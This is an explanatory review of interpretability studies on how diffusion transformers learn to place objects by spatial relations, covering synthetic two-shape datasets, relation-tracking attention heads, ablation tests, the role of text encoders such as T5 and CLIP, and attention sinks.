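Each of the 10,000 training pictures is 128×128 pixels and shows two different shapes, chosen from a circle, a square and a triangle. One is red and the other blue, each is about 32 pixels wide, and their positions are random. A program writes the caption from the coordinates. If the centres are within 5 pixels of each other horizontally, the relation is "above" or "below", and if they are within 5 pixels vertically, it is "left" or "right". In the remaining pictures, the relation is "in front of" or "behind" if the shapes overlap noticeably, and otherwise one of four diagonals, such as "upper left". The program also varies the wording ("higher than" for "above", for example) and drops each colour word half the time.

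These rules make some relations much rarer than others. With random positions, the shapes should be diagonal to each other in nearly two-thirds of the pictures and overlap in about a quarter. "Above", "below", "left" and "right" together should make up only about a tenth, or about 240 pictures for each relation.

The denoiser copies PixArt's design and uses an 8 by 8 grid of image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so a shape is about two tokens wide. The largest model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the smallest has three layers with three heads each.

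Wang and colleagues replaced the text encoder with fixed random vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each text token that occurs in the captions. They scaled these vectors to about the same length as T5's and added a position code, a pattern of sines and cosines that differs for each place in the prompt. The vector for "above" is therefore no closer to "higher" than to "circle", and it contains no information about the rest of the prompt. The denoiser has to learn any connection between "above" and height by training on the pictures.

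### How accurate the models are

A program finds the shapes in each generated picture and checks whether the requested shapes are present, whether the requested colours are present, whether each shape has the colour requested for it (binding), and whether the relation holds. The main relation check is loose. For "above", the first shape's centre must be more than 8 pixels higher than the second's, however far it is to one side. A strict check requires the same category that the caption program would have assigned. The table gives percentages for 264 prompts with 50 pictures each.

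| Model | Shapes | Colours | Binding | Relation, loose | Relation, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (12 layers) | 87.7 | 92.8 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Mini (6 layers) | 86.5 | 91.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 64.4 |
| Micro (6 layers, half as wide) | 72.6 | 68.3 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.5 |
| Nano (3 layers) | 36.0 | 53.1 | 19.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Largest, without position codes for words | 85.9 | 89.9 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 19.2 |

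Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that all the models can learn the task "to near-perfect accuracy", but the largest model scored 84.3% and the two smallest did far worse. The phrase fits the relation taken by itself. A picture can pass the relation check only if it has passed the binding check, which 85.5% of the largest model's pictures did, so 98.6% of the pictures that passed the binding check also passed the relation check. When the model drew the right shapes in the right colours, it almost always arranged them correctly by the loose rule. Most of its failures were wrong or missing shapes.

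The last row shows why the model needs word order. Cross-attention ignores the order of the text vectors, so without position codes the model can't distinguish "red square above blue circle" from the prompts that swap the colours, the shapes or both. A model that drew the right shapes 86% of the time and guessed among these four scenes would score about 21%, almost exactly what this model scored.

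### Ten million maps, one score per head

Generating the test pictures produced over 10 million attention maps. A plain average of them would be of little use, because the square is in a different place in every picture. Wang and colleagues developed a summary they call the attention synopsis, which follows the objects instead of fixed positions:

1. Generate 49 pictures for each of 96 prompts and record every cross-attention map.
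2. Outline each shape in the finished picture and shrink the outline to the 8 by 8 grid.
3. Sort the words of the prompt by role: relation, shape, colour or filler.
4. For each head, add up the attention that one object's image tokens give to the words in one role.
5. Average the results over pictures and steps.

In symbols, the score of one head at one step is

score = Σ M(i) A(i, j) R(j)

A(i, j) is the attention from image token i to word j, M(i) is the fraction of token i that the object covers, and R(j) is 1 for words in the chosen role and 0 for the others. Suppose the square covers two image tokens completely and half of a third, and their attention to "above" is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is 0.6 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 1.2.

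Each pairing of an object with a role gives a table of 144 scores, one for every head in the largest model. For the first-named object and the relation words, head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8, counting both from zero) scored far higher than the others. For the second object, a few heads scored high. The mini and micro models also developed relation heads, which responded similarly across shapes and phrasings.

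The outlines come from finished pictures. At the first step, the "square's tokens" are the places where a square will later appear, so a high score at that step can't be a reaction to a visible square.

### A gradient over the canvas

L2H8 is active from the first step, when the latent is still pure noise. The image tokens do contain something else at that point, a fixed position code for their row and column. To find out whether this code could explain the head's behaviour, Wang and colleagues computed

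s(x, y) = (p W_Q) · (r W_K)

Here p is the position code at column x and row y, r is the vector for a relation word after the denoiser first processes the text, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. This calculation uses only the model's weights and doesn't require generating a picture.

For "above", the scores form a smooth gradient that is highest at the top of the canvas and falls towards the bottom. The other relation words produce gradients in their own directions. The researchers turned this into a quick search for relation heads by comparing each head's scores with an ideal ramp,

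T(x, y) = d_x x + d_y y

where (d_x, d_y) is an arrow pointing in the direction of the relation. A head whose gradients match the ramps for all eight relations is a candidate, although the match alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

Wang and colleagues found that L2H8's map for the phrase "below and to the right of" was the sum of its maps for "below" and "right". A three-by-three grid illustrates the addition, with each gradient running from −1 to 1. In each cell, the first number is the score for "below" and the second is the score for "right".

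| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the exponentials of the scores for all the other words add up to 5, and those for the two relation words add up to 5.44 at the bottom right, the softmax gives the relation words a combined 52% of the attention there. They get 29% in the centre, 13% at the top left, and 38% in the corners that fit only one of the words. The weights don't follow the sums exactly, but they are highest in the correct corner.

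A gradient favours a direction without fixing an exact position. This suits the task because many positions are below and to the right of a given object, and it lets the starting noise influence which one is used.

In later steps, L2H8's attention concentrates on the object that is forming, but this could be a result of the object's placement. The gradient at the first step is better evidence that the head helps decide where the object goes.

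### From a tag to a shape

L2H8 also writes a vector into each image token, in proportion to the token's attention to the relation words. This vector, which Wang and colleagues call a tag, marks the tokens that should become the first-named object.

Two layers later, head 3 in layer 4 (L4H3) links each object to its shape word. For "red square is below and to the right of the blue circle", the tokens where the square will appear attend to "square", and those where the circle will appear attend to "circle". The link doesn't depend on the relation or on which shape the prompt names first. L4H3 therefore has to match the tag for the first object with whichever shape word came first. With random vectors, only the position codes in the text can supply that order.

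L4H3 is mainly active from step 4 to step 8 of 14, later than L2H8. In one example, the model's running estimate of the finished picture clearly showed both objects in their final places between steps 4 and 6, which is 29% to 43% of the way through. This is within the range in which layouts became hard to change in the U-Net experiments.

### Removing heads and injecting a tag

To test whether the two heads affect the picture, Wang and colleagues removed the information a single head took from one group of words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Removing what L2H8 took from the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while the same change to other heads had negligible effects. Placing the shapes at random would satisfy the loose rule almost as often, in about 30% of pictures, because the rule for "above" by itself accepts about 40% of all layouts. The model therefore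 evidently had little control over the arrangement without this head. The paper doesn't explain why the starting accuracy of 67% is well below the 84.3% in its table.

Removing L4H3's contribution from the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, and again no other head had much effect. Guessing which two of the three shapes to draw would succeed a third of the time, so most of the information about shape must still have reached the picture by other routes. The shape check ignores location, so the drop shows that L4H3 helps to draw the requested shapes, but not that it decides which shape goes where.

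In the injection test, Wang and colleagues examined that link more directly by building artificial image tokens from the position codes and adding L2H8's output as a tag. When they fed these tokens to L4H3, the tagged tokens attended to "square". Without the tag, the attention showed no obvious pattern. L2H8's output is therefore enough to direct L4H3's attention, at least when the two heads are connected without the layers between them.

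This test examined only the attention map, not a generated image. A stronger test would run "square above circle" and "square below circle" from the same seed and copy only L2H8's output from one run into the other. If the objects changed places, that would show that the tag controls the layout in the working model. The paper doesn't report this experiment for the random-vector models.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the nano model has no relation head and performs poorly on relations. This is weaker support than it seems, because nano seldom drew two correctly coloured shapes. When it did, 46% of the pictures had the right relation (9.0 out of 19.5), which is better than random placement. Nano's low score therefore comes mostly from failing to draw the objects, and the model learned a little about relations without a clear relation head.

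### Why relations come last

The models learned colours first, then shapes, then binding, and finally relations. The gaps between these stages were wider with random vectors than with T5. The order is partly due to the scoring, since a picture can pass the relation check only if it also passes the binding check. Dividing relation accuracy by binding accuracy at each point in training would give a fairer comparison.

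Two earlier studies of single shapes offer explanations for why models learn combined abilities late. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained U-Nets on only some of the eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The models learned those combinations first. Around epoch 20, they learned the combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around epoch 40.

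Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. If a model has probability p of learning a simple ability at each training step, the probability that it has learned all n abilities after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the probability after 20 steps is 64% for one ability but 26% for three together. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 87%. The combined ability starts late and catches up quickly, although each part improves smoothly. When Okawa and colleagues scored the small blue triangle by adding its properties instead of multiplying them, progress looked smooth too. The relation check of Wang and colleagues is similar to multiplying, because one wrong shape or colour fails the picture.

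Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked at why some properties come before others. They define a property's concept signal as

σ = |∂G/∂z|

which measures how much the picture G changes when the property z changes. Increasing the contrast between the red and the blue made the models learn colour faster, and increasing the difference between large and small circles did the same for size.

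The model may learn relations last because it can't use a relation word properly until it can tell which object is which. This seems likelier than an explanation based on concept signal, since changing "above" to "below" moves both shapes and so changes at least as many pixels as recolouring them. Park, Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often relational and that their setup is simpler.

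They also found that a model can have an ability before it responds correctly to ordinary prompts. Their training pictures included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. In some training runs, the model could draw small blue circles on request after about 8,000 steps, while in others it never could. When the researchers exaggerated the colour values in the input or edited the model's internal vectors, it succeeded in every run from about 6,000 steps. Relations may develop similarly. Li and Wang report in *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* that the heads in a small T5 model formed about 200 epochs before accuracy rose.

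### What a world of two shapes leaves out

Wang and colleagues' training set should contain every pair of shapes in every relation, with about 40 pictures of each ordered pair even for "above". High accuracy on these prompts therefore doesn't show that a model could apply "above" to a pair that never appeared in that relation during training. The circuit suggests that it could, because L2H8 responds to the relation word whatever the shapes are.

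Results from a similar testbed are less encouraging. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models on rendered scenes with a brown sphere and a second sphere in any of ten colours and any of ten directions. Accuracy was over 90% when every direction was present in training. They then withheld some combinations of colour and direction, but kept each colour and each direction in other combinations. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the models did on the missing ones, and performance fell more on relations than on colour binding or counting.

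Wrong colours were usually similar to the correct colour, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong directions were scattered around the circle. A model with a smooth gradient for each direction should tend to miss by a small angle. Jeong and colleagues gave their models each direction as a separate category instead of in words, so their models may have learned a different solution from the one with L2H8.

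Variety in the training data seems to matter more than its amount. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on many combinations of properties, with a few pictures of each, did better than models trained on few combinations with many pictures of each. In another of their experiments, the task was to draw a single circle at exact coordinates. Accuracy was 97% for new positions between the training positions, but 30% for positions at least 4 pixels outside the training area. Wang and colleagues placed objects randomly across nearly the whole canvas in their dataset, so their tests never required a model to place objects outside the area covered in training.

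A tag for "the first object" is enough when a scene has only two objects, but "a cup left of a plate and above a spoon" requires the model to keep several relations separate. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether models could draw more objects than their training scenes contained, and only some could. In the successful models, the prediction at each place depended on only a few pixels and a few conditions. Imposing this restriction on a model that had failed made it succeed. The circuit with L2H8 and L4H3 is selective in a comparable way, since each tagged token takes information mainly from one shape word, but nobody has tested it with a third shape.

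Real pictures also differ from flat shapes in that some objects have usual positions, such as lamps above tables, while a square is as likely to be above a circle as below it. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their methods to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model. It followed the requested relation to a meaningful extent for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, partly because some objects tended to appear on one side regardless of the prompt. The researchers searched the weights and found three heads with suitable gradients, but didn't report removing them.

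There is some evidence that large denoisers can derive relations from separate words, as the random-vector models have to. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with the average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it had the same position. The new vector kept the word's meaning and position but lost the context of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 [klein] still produced pictures that a vision-language model rated about as good as the usual ones. The three models could also distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse.

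How large models do this is less clear. *DifFRACT* identified features for "left" and "right" in the text tokens of a large transformer. With the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the feature for "left" contributed to drawing the red object. With the sides swapped, the feature for "right" did. These features describe a place on the canvas, not a relation between two objects. The study found no clearly interpretable spatial features in the image tokens, where a tag like L2H8's would be, though such a tag may still exist in a form the method can't isolate. Editing the text features was also difficult. A weak edit left the composition unchanged in 98.8% of pictures, and an edit ten times as strong degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition.

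## How much of a relation the text encoder has already written into the words

In Wang and colleagues' random-vector models, only the vector for "above" contained the relation. A pretrained text encoder mixes information between words before the denoiser receives their vectors, so the vector for "circle" may also contain information about "above".

The text encoder determines which words in the prompt can affect a given word's vector. T5 lets each word attend to the whole prompt, while CLIP and the language model Gemma let a word attend only to itself and earlier words. In "square above circle", CLIP's vector for "square" therefore can't contain information about "above", but its vector for "circle" can contain information about the whole phrase.

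### The relation inside "circle"

Wang and colleagues trained the same 12-layer denoiser on the same captions, with T5 in place of the random vectors. The T5 model arranged the shapes correctly in 80.8% of pictures, close to the random-vector model's 84.3%. But in their attention synopsis, they no longer found a head that clearly linked the shapes to the relation words.

They then hid one word at a time from the image tokens, after T5 had processed the full prompt. Hiding the relation word, a colour word or a filler word made little difference. Hiding the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and hiding the second lowered it by 50%. Hiding the token that marks the end of the sentence ruined the pictures altogether.

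The model could evidently get the relation without the relation word. The 50% drop is weaker evidence that the relation came from the second shape word, because without that word the model often draws the wrong shape, and such a picture automatically fails the relation check. Shape and binding accuracy also fell by 50%. If these figures are taken at face value, the model arranged the objects about as well as before when it still drew the right ones, so other words must have supplied the relation too.

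To measure how much of the relation is in the second shape word, Wang and colleagues modelled its vector as a sum:

vector = average + second shape + second colour + first shape + relation

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the vector for "circle" had only one entry, with these values:

| | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| After "above" | 5 | 7 |
| After "below" | 1 | 3 |

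The average is 4. "Above" adds 2 and "below" subtracts 2, while "blue" adds 1 and "red" subtracts 1. The squared distances from the average add up to 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. The relation accounts for 4 × 2² = 16 of this, or 80% of the variance, and the colour for the other 20%.

In T5's real vectors, which have 4,096 entries, the relation accounted for 12.1% of the variance and the second shape for 37.5%. The denoiser first passes these vectors through a small learned network, which raised the relation's share to 21.3% and lowered the shape's to 14.9%, so training had made the relation more prominent. The simple sum left 27% of the variance unexplained before this network and 47% after it, and some of this may also depend on the relation.

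These shares show that the relation is present but don't establish whether the denoiser uses it. To test that, Wang and colleagues edited the vector. In the example above, changing "above" to "below" for the red circle means subtracting 2 and adding −2, which turns 5 into 1. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they took the vector for "square", subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours, even though the prompt still contained the words "lower left" with their original vectors.

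This is the best evidence that the layout can depend on a shape word. However, adding three times the usual amount makes the edit stronger than any natural difference between prompts, and the paper gives examples instead of a success rate. The edit shows that the second shape word can override the relation word, but not how much each word contributes in an ordinary run.

The T5 model still turns the relation into a gradient over the canvas. When Wang and colleagues searched the weights using the relation part of the second shape word, head 7 in layer 3 produced a smooth gradient for each direction. The T5 model differs from the random-vector model mainly in which word supplies the direction.

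### What one extra "the" does

All the training captions followed the pattern "square is above circle", with optional colours. Wang and colleagues tested the models on slightly different wordings. The table gives the percentage relation accuracy for their largest models, including a version that uses CLIP.

| Wording | T5 | Random vectors | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 80.8 | 84.3 | 75.9 |
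| square is above the circle | 49.8 | 86.2 | 78.2 |
| square above circle | 60.8 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| square above the circle | 40.0 | 84.2 | 76.8 |
| the square is above the circle | 52.9 | 83.3 | 79.4 |

Adding "the" before the second object made the T5 model slightly better at drawing the right shapes in the right colours, which it did in 89.4% of pictures, up from 82.0%. But among the pictures with correct objects, the share with the right relation fell from 98.5% to 56%.

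Adding "the" changes T5's vector for "circle", and part of that change lies along the directions that the denoiser treats as relations. Without "the", the gradient from head 7 in layer 3 ran almost exactly opposite to the named direction, with a cosine of −0.98. That would fit a head that places the second object, since the circle belongs at the bottom when the square is above it. With "the", the cosine was 0.45. As a result, the shapes were shifted in the pictures. Their average offset over all eight relations should be zero, but the first shape was 34 pixels further left and 25 pixels higher than the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide.

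Wang and colleagues conclude that reading the object and the relation from the same word makes a model brittle. Their own CLIP version is a counterexample, because it also depends mostly on the second shape word and hardly needs the relation word, yet adding "the" did not hurt it. The narrow training captions probably also contributed to the T5 model's brittleness. "Circle" appeared in only one kind of sentence in those captions, so the model did not have to learn which changes in the word's vector to ignore. Training it on varied captions would show whether the weakness persists.

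### A T5 model that seems to read the relation word

Li and Wang reached a different result with a 6-layer denoiser that also uses T5. Binxu Wang is an author of both papers. They found two heads, in the first two layers, that turn each relation token into a directional pattern over the 8 by 8 grid. Removing one head lowered spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. Removing both lowered it by 64 percentage points, about 9 more than the sum of the two separate losses. This suggests that each head partly makes up for the loss of the other.

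A later stage, which matches shapes and colours to places, was spread across layer 2. Removing it alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with the first-layer heads damaged colours and shapes much more than expected from the separate effects. An experiment that removed parts one at a time and measured only spatial accuracy would have missed this stage.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a T5 model uses the relation word. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues also trained a 6-layer T5 model, and the word "the" lowered its relation accuracy from 81.0% to 48.7%, almost the same drop as in the 12-layer model.

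The difference between the tests matters more. Wang and colleagues hid a word from every head, while Li and Wang removed a head, along with everything it reads from any word. If T5 writes a similar direction for "above" into both the relation word and "circle", one head could respond to both. That head could still read the direction from "circle" when the relation word is hidden, but removing the head would cut off both words, so the two results could be true of the same model.

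Researchers could test whether the model has two copies of the relation to draw on by removing what the head takes from the relation word, then what it takes from the second shape word, and then both. If only the combined removal had much effect, the model would have two copies. Another possibility is that the two models learned different solutions, since nothing in the task favours one word over the other.

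### Whether large models need the mixed vectors

Wang and colleagues' evidence from PixArt-Sigma, which also uses T5, is limited. The model follows relations for few pairs of objects, and the masking test covered only the prompt it followed most accurately, "A dog is on the left of a human". The relation word contained most of the spatial information, and the nouns contained some of it. In Wang and colleagues' small T5 model, hiding the relation word made little difference, though they consider the two results consistent. If anything, the PixArt-Sigma result fits Li and Wang's account better.

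Spingarn and colleagues tested larger transformers with averaged word vectors, which keep a word's position but not its context. For most models and benchmarks, a vision-language model judged the resulting pictures no worse than ordinary ones in at least 65% of cases. It judged the ordinary pictures no worse than those made from averaged vectors in 70% to 90% of cases. When the vectors also lost the word's position, their pictures were no worse than ordinary ones in a little over 50% of cases. On very long prompts, pictures made from the vectors with positions were no worse in only 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

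These figures suggest that large transformers can often work out how words fit together without help from the encoder. They don't measure how often the objects were in the right places, because a verdict of "no worse" also covers cases where both pictures are wrong. They also don't show whether the models normally work out the relation themselves. With ordinary vectors, a model might take the relation from "circle" and rely on the relation word only when the context is missing.

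U-Nets almost always failed the same test, with pictures from context-free vectors no worse in only 4% of cases for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both models use CLIP, so the encoder could be responsible. To separate the two factors, Spingarn and colleagues compared a transformer and a U-Net with the same T5 encoder on a synthetic task modelled on that of Wang and colleagues. The rates were 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net, so the type of denoiser matters too.

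### What a single word can draw

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) study what information the vectors of individual words contain by generating images from them. They encode a full prompt, keep the vectors of one word or phrase, and replace the others with vectors from a prompt made entirely of padding. A vision-language model then checks what the image shows.

In FLUX.1 schnell, which relies mainly on T5, one or two tokens usually contained the meaning of a whole phrase. T5 splits "pelican" into three pieces, and only the middle one, "lic", produced a pelican. Removing the unneeded tokens left nearly all the successful pictures intact and reduced the failure rate from 16.5% to 13.0%. A faint heat map for one piece of a word may therefore mean only that another piece contains the meaning.

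Kaplan and colleagues tested whether information had passed between words by generating two images of each item, one from its vector in the full prompt and one from its vector when encoded alone. If another item from the prompt appeared only in the first image, the encoder had mixed the two. This happened in 11% of 15,950 pairs and sometimes caused mistakes. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced an image of a pool table. On 110 prompts chosen to invite such confusion, replacing the misread word's vector with one encoded separately from the rest of the prompt cut the error rate in FLUX.1 schnell from 94% to 14%.

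This test can detect only content that appears as an object or a visible property, so the low figure of 11% doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues. If a vector for "circle" also contained "above", the model would still draw one circle. The circle might be low in the picture, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure positions. Measuring them would be an easy way to look for relations in the nouns of large models. Researchers could encode "a square above a circle" and "a square below a circle", draw only the circle from each, and compare its height over many seeds.

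Padding tokens could also contain the relation. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) kept either the real words or the padding and replaced the rest with padding from an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose text encoders stayed fixed during training, did not use the padding. Two models whose encoders were trained for image generation used it. In one of them, built on the language model LLaMA, pictures made from the padding alone were more like the ordinary pictures than pictures made from the words alone were.

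FLUX is an intermediate case because its padding contains almost nothing useful when it leaves the encoder but takes in content through joint attention during denoising. Pictures made from this padding alone had a CLIP similarity to the prompt of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for normal pictures and 0.10 for empty padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding supplied the cosy look but not the scene described. *Padding Tone* measures only overall similarity, so its results don't show whether padding ever helps to place objects.

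Another method follows the prompt through the encoder layer by layer. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) takes the vectors of all the tokens after layer l, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and generates a picture from the result:

picture = Denoise(norm(h_l))

With the prompt "a square above a circle", the first layer at which the square appeared above the circle would be the first at which the denoiser could use the relation. An earlier layer might already contain the relation in a form the denoiser couldn't use, because the denoiser was trained only on the last layer's output.

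### What CLIP keeps and loses

Many researchers blame CLIP when older models place objects poorly. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) examined where CLIP loses the relation. They took captions of photographs and changed one word, such as "on" to "beneath" or "red" to "blue". They trained a probe to identify the relation or the colour in the original captions, then tested whether it identified the new one in the edited captions. The scores below are accuracy minus the rate expected from guessing, so a perfect score is 0.917 for colour and 0.938 for relations.

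| Input to the probe | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, which summarises the caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Token of the changed word | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Word counts, without CLIP | 0.332 | 0.372 |

The caption's summary vector retains colour about as well as the caption's word counts do, but it loses most of the relation. Part of the loss comes from encoding several sentences in one vector. When the vector summarised only the edited sentence, the relation score rose to 0.487, still about half the score from word counts.

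The near-perfect score for the changed word is unsurprising, since the vector for "on" should encode which word it is. Telling "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" is harder. A probe on the summary was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it may have succeeded partly by detecting which caption was more plausible.

These results matter less for image generation than they seem to, because Stable Diffusion's cross-attention reads every word's vector, not just the summary. In Wang and colleagues' CLIP model, those vectors were enough to arrange two shapes correctly in 76% of pictures. That model used the larger CLIP encoder from SDXL, but Garg and Shani found that larger CLIP encoders were no better at keeping the relation in the summary. The word vectors therefore probably contain information about word order that the summary loses.

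CLIP also retains more about attributes than its reputation suggests. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes on its text embeddings could identify which attribute belonged to which object, with accuracy up to 1.00 compared with 0.12 for a random baseline. *TIE* (2026) traces this binding to the first layer of CLIP's text encoder. Masking an attribute in that layer often weakened or removed it in the picture, while masking it in later layers had much less effect. This is consistent with the first layer copying "red" into the vector for "square", after which the denoiser no longer depends on the word "red". Neither study tested whether the same happens to "above".

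### Language models as encoders

The results so far suggest that large language models used as text encoders mix the words more. In Sana, which uses Gemma, Kaplan and colleagues found information passing between items in 17% of pairs, compared with 11% in FLUX.1 schnell. In Sana, it passed only from earlier items to later ones. For example, in "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affected "hat", but "hat" did not affect "black baseball". With such an encoder, a relation is more likely to be found in the later noun than in the earlier one.

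FLUX.2 [klein], which uses the language model Qwen3, also had the largest drop in CLIP similarity between picture and prompt when Spingarn and colleagues removed the context. On GenEval prompts, its score fell from 34.6 to 32.7, and to 30.5 without word positions. Stable Diffusion 3, which uses T5 and CLIP encoders, stayed at 33.4 throughout. FLUX.2 may therefore rely more on its encoder. However, the models differ in many other ways, and Garg and Shani's results show that CLIP similarity is a poor measure of spatial relations.

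Using a language model as the text encoder doesn't guarantee correct placement. *CCG Diffusion* shows an example in which Sana, prompted for a chicken on the right of a suitcase, drew the chicken standing on top of it. No study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' masking test on a large model with a language-model encoder, so it isn't known which words these models use to place an object on the right.

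### Reading a map for "above"

A blank attention map for "above" doesn't show that the model failed to use the relation. Wang and colleagues' T5 model arranged its shapes correctly in four out of five pictures without depending on the relation word, yet someone looking only at that word's maps would have concluded that the model couldn't use the relation. The same problem affects the weak preposition maps that Tang and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion, since CLIP can also encode a relation in a later noun.

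The map for a noun is ambiguous for the same reason. Early in generation, a map for "circle" that is bright across the lower half of the canvas may show the denoiser using information about "above" from the circle's vector, before any circle has formed. Later, the map for the same word may outline the finished object. A heat map summed over all steps combines both kinds of attention.

Swapping word vectors would be more informative than comparing attention maps. A researcher could encode "a square above a circle" and "a square below a circle", generate both pictures from the same seed, and copy the vector of one word at a time from the second prompt into the first. If copying "circle" reverses the objects and copying the relation word doesn't, the model is taking the relation from "circle", whatever the maps look like. If neither swap works alone, copying both would test whether the two words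 contain the same information. In joint-attention models, the text tokens keep exchanging information inside the denoiser, so the researcher would need to repeat the swap at later layers.

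## When strong attention does not mean importance

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that a token matters to the output. Language researchers debated this before text-to-image diffusion models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks that classify texts and answer questions. They found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted after training aren't a fair alternative. When they trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful than the originals to a second, simpler model.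 They argued that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, though not necessarily the only one.

### Blocking the most attended token

In image models, researchers can test the assumption by blocking a heavily attended token and drawing the picture again from the same seed. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3, a joint-attention model. For each head at each denoising step, they computed the average attention that each token received:

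m_j = (1/N) Σ A_ij

Here A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, the sum runs over every i, and N is the number of tokens. The token with the highest m is that head's attention sink. To block it, they subtracted 10,000 from its score before the softmax, which reduces its weight to practically zero.

The sinks were strongest in the middle of the network. In layer 12, the top token received about 9.5% of a head's attention, though the sequence had more than 4,000 tokens. All but one of the 48,000 recorded sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa didn't establish whether these were words, punctuation or padding.

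They then generated pictures for the 553 GenEval prompts. CLIP-T measures how well a picture matches its prompt, HPS-v2 automatically estimates how much people would like the picture, and LPIPS measures how different it looks from the picture made without blocking.

| Tokens blocked in each head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
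| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Wu and Summa treat changes in CLIP-T below 0.002 as negligible, and all three changes are below that threshold. They conclude that the sinks aren't necessary for matching the picture to the prompt.

The images did change. In a separate test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa used a harsher method that blocked the same token in every head of layer 12. Blocking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, over six times the 0.053 for a random token. Blocking the top five sinks gave 0.436, compared with 0.104 for five random tokens. In their examples, the objects in the prompt remained, but the layout, viewpoint and style often changed.

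The random control exaggerates how special the sinks are. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so a random token is usually one small patch of the picture, while the sinks are almost all text. In another test, blocking the text sinks changed the picture much more (0.160) than blocking the image sinks (0.037). A comparison with random text tokens would show whether sinks matter more than other text tokens.

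### Whether CLIP-T would notice a broken relation

CLIP-T is the cosine similarity between two vectors from CLIP:

CLIP-T = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

Here t summarises the prompt and v summarises the picture. The score would be 1 if t and v pointed in the same direction, but it is only about 0.33 for ordinary Stable Diffusion 3 pictures.

Garg and Shani found that CLIP's summary of a caption loses most of its spatial relations, so CLIP-T can't be very sensitive to them. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly on photographs, using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to choose between a correct caption and one with its two objects swapped. It chose correctly 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If blocking the sinks had put the circle above the square, the CLIP-T score would probably have hardly changed.

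Averaging makes such errors even harder to detect, because only 100 of the 553 prompts concern position. If blocking broke the relation in 20 of them and each error lowered CLIP-T by 0.01, the average would fall by 20 × 0.01/553, or about 0.0004. That is a fifth of the margin that Wu and Summa treat as negligible.

They also scored the pictures with BLIP2, a model that answers questions about images, and found no change over the whole set. They don't report BLIP2's results for position separately, and they acknowledge that catching subtle compositional errors may require an object detector or human judges. GenEval includes an object detector, but they used only GenEval's prompts.

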